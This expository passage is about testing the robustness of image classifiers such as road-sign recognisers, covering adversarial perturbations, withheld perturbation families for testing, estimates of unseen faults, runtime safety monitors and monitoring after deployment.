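A simplified classifier might multiply the brightness of each pixel in a 100 × 100 image by either +w or −w, add up the results and output "stop" if the total is above zero. If noise moves every pixel up or down by ε at random, the total changes with a standard deviation of √10,000 × wε, or 100wε. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the total by 10,000wε, a hundred times that standard deviation.

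Suppose the total for one photograph is 600wε above zero. Random noise has to shift the total by six standard deviations to change the label, which happens about once in a billion attempts. The attacker needs to move each pixel by only 0.06ε. If ε is 20 of the 255 brightness steps, that is 1.2 steps, which most people wouldn't notice. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes their gradients give an attacker much the same information as the weights do here. A tester could try a million random noise patterns and miss a failure that an attacker finds in seconds.

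A low average failure rate also offers little protection once an attacker has found an input that causes a failure, because the attacker can use it repeatedly, perhaps against every car with the same classifier.

Testing against one kind of attack doesn't cover the others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added four new attacks to the usual ones and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks that the models hadn't met in training. Success against attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary corruptions either. Mu and Gilmer tested three networks trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, and they made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many mistakes on the corrupted digits as an ordinary network did. One of them had learned to treat every pixel as simply black or white, which cancels small changes but is no help against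 large ones. (On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, training against attacks does improve robustness to corruptions, so the effect depends on the task.)

### Failures count for more than passes

No number of passes can prove that a model is robust throughout its operating domain, because that claim covers every condition in the domain. One failure refutes the claim if the perturbation left the correct answer unchanged, could occur in use, and increased the error by more than chance would explain. A road-sign classifier that can't read a mosaic of tiny pictures has a weakness, but this doesn't refute the claim, because drivers won't need the classifier to read one.

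A pass is still evidence that a model is robust to unforeseen inputs, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a fragile model would also pass the test. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be robust or fragile on unforeseen inputs, and that a robust model would pass 95% of the time.

| Chance that a fragile model passes | Probability that the model is robust, given a pass |
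|---|---|
| 90%, because it trained on the tested families | 51% |
| 30%, because the families are new to it | 76% |

The first test hardly changes the assessor's opinion, however many photographs it uses, but the second does change it. The most direct way to strengthen a pass is therefore to withhold some of the test families from the developers.

### Withholding families

Mintun and colleagues propose dividing perturbation families into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing, as machine-learning researchers do with data. The sets have to be dissimilar, since testing on speckle noise after training on Gaussian noise would repeat the mistake described above. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure can help developers choose the sets, although it predicted errors poorly for some perturbations, such as changes in brightness.

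An independent safety assessor could choose the withheld families after the developers have finished the model, ideally by drawing them at random from a written list of hazards, such as the 954 camera hazards that Hu and colleagues kept for their study. Random drawing makes the earlier calculation valid. If the model passes on 15 hazards drawn from that list, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most about 18% of the list. This doesn't cover hazards missing from the list, but it is a far stronger claim than the developers could make from 15 families they chose themselves. The main obstacle is cost, because some of the hazards drawn will need staged photographs instead of a line of code.

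A withheld perturbation family can test unforeseen inputs only once, because if the model fails, the developers will train on that family and the next version's pass will be much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C for the same reason. When a supplier doesn't disclose its training data, the assessor can't be sure that a family was new to the model, which is a good reason to use unpublished perturbations.

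### Recorded field faults

ISO's bottom-up approach adds perturbation families based on recorded failures, and Windmann and colleagues say that every deployment needs validation against its own recorded faults. These faults are useful because they come from the conditions in which the system operates.

The records can also show how much is still missing. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next observation will be of an entirely new kind with a simple formula, the Good–Turing estimate:

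P(next fault is of a new kind) ≈ kinds of fault recorded exactly once / total number of recorded faults

If a team has recorded 200 faults, and 12 kinds of fault appear just once among them, about 6% of future faults will be of a kind that isn't in the records. If the team then records another 200, and only four kinds appear just once among all 400, the estimate falls to 1%. This is one of the few ways to estimate how often unforeseen inputs will occur, and it requires only a well-kept log.

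The estimate assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so it doesn't apply when the cars move to a colder country. It measures how often new kinds of fault occur, not how much harm they do. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which may include a misread sign that caused no accident or sudden braking.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also be safe on an input that its model gets wrong, if something else detects the problem in time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) surveys components that watch a model's inputs, internal activity or outputs and trigger a safe response. The right response depends on the problem. Noise from a faulty camera may call for filtering or a backup sensor. If a dog runs in front of a car whose model has no category for dogs, the model can't give a correct answer even from a clean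 image, so the car has to slow down without one.

Many such monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones still produce errors.

False alarms limit what a monitor can do. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 signs are unfamiliar and the classifier gets 40 of those wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of these errors but also raises an alarm at 2% of ordinary signs would catch 36 errors and raise about 2,000 false alarms, or roughly 55 for every error caught. If each alarm hands control to the driver, the driver will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

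A monitor's detection rate can also vary from one kind of threat to another, so Ferreira and colleagues say developers must test it on every threat their safety analysis identifies. A detection rate of, say, 90% therefore applies only to the threats tested, and the monitor may miss an unforeseen input that the model also gets wrong. Attackers can probably fool a general-purpose monitor too, so deliberate attacks call for a specialised one. An independent source such as a map of stop signs avoids much of this problem, because it can reveal a missed sign whatever the cause.

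### Monitoring after deployment

The last safeguard is to keep measuring once people are using the system. ISO's draft requires operators to check whether the conditions of use still match those in which the developers validated the model. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. Testing it on Austrian German doesn't make Austria part of its domain, but users can learn from the result what to expect there. A later re-evaluation has to repeat the original validation and document how both the model and the domain have changed.

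Monitoring can find families of perturbations that no list contained, because its inputs come from real use. It is slow when problems are rare and someone has to work out the correct answers. If an unforeseen condition causes an error at one sign in 10,000, the team has to check about 30,000 randomly chosen signs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. Checking the signs where the monitor raised an alarm, or where the camera disagreed with the map, will usually find errors faster. The team still needs the random sample, because only that sample can include errors that nothing flagged.

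A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 40 signs a day would make this error about four times a day from the first day. A trial with 20 cars would make it about once every 12 days. The team would learn about the problem more slowly, but far fewer people would be exposed to it, and a trained driver in each car could take over when the error occurred.
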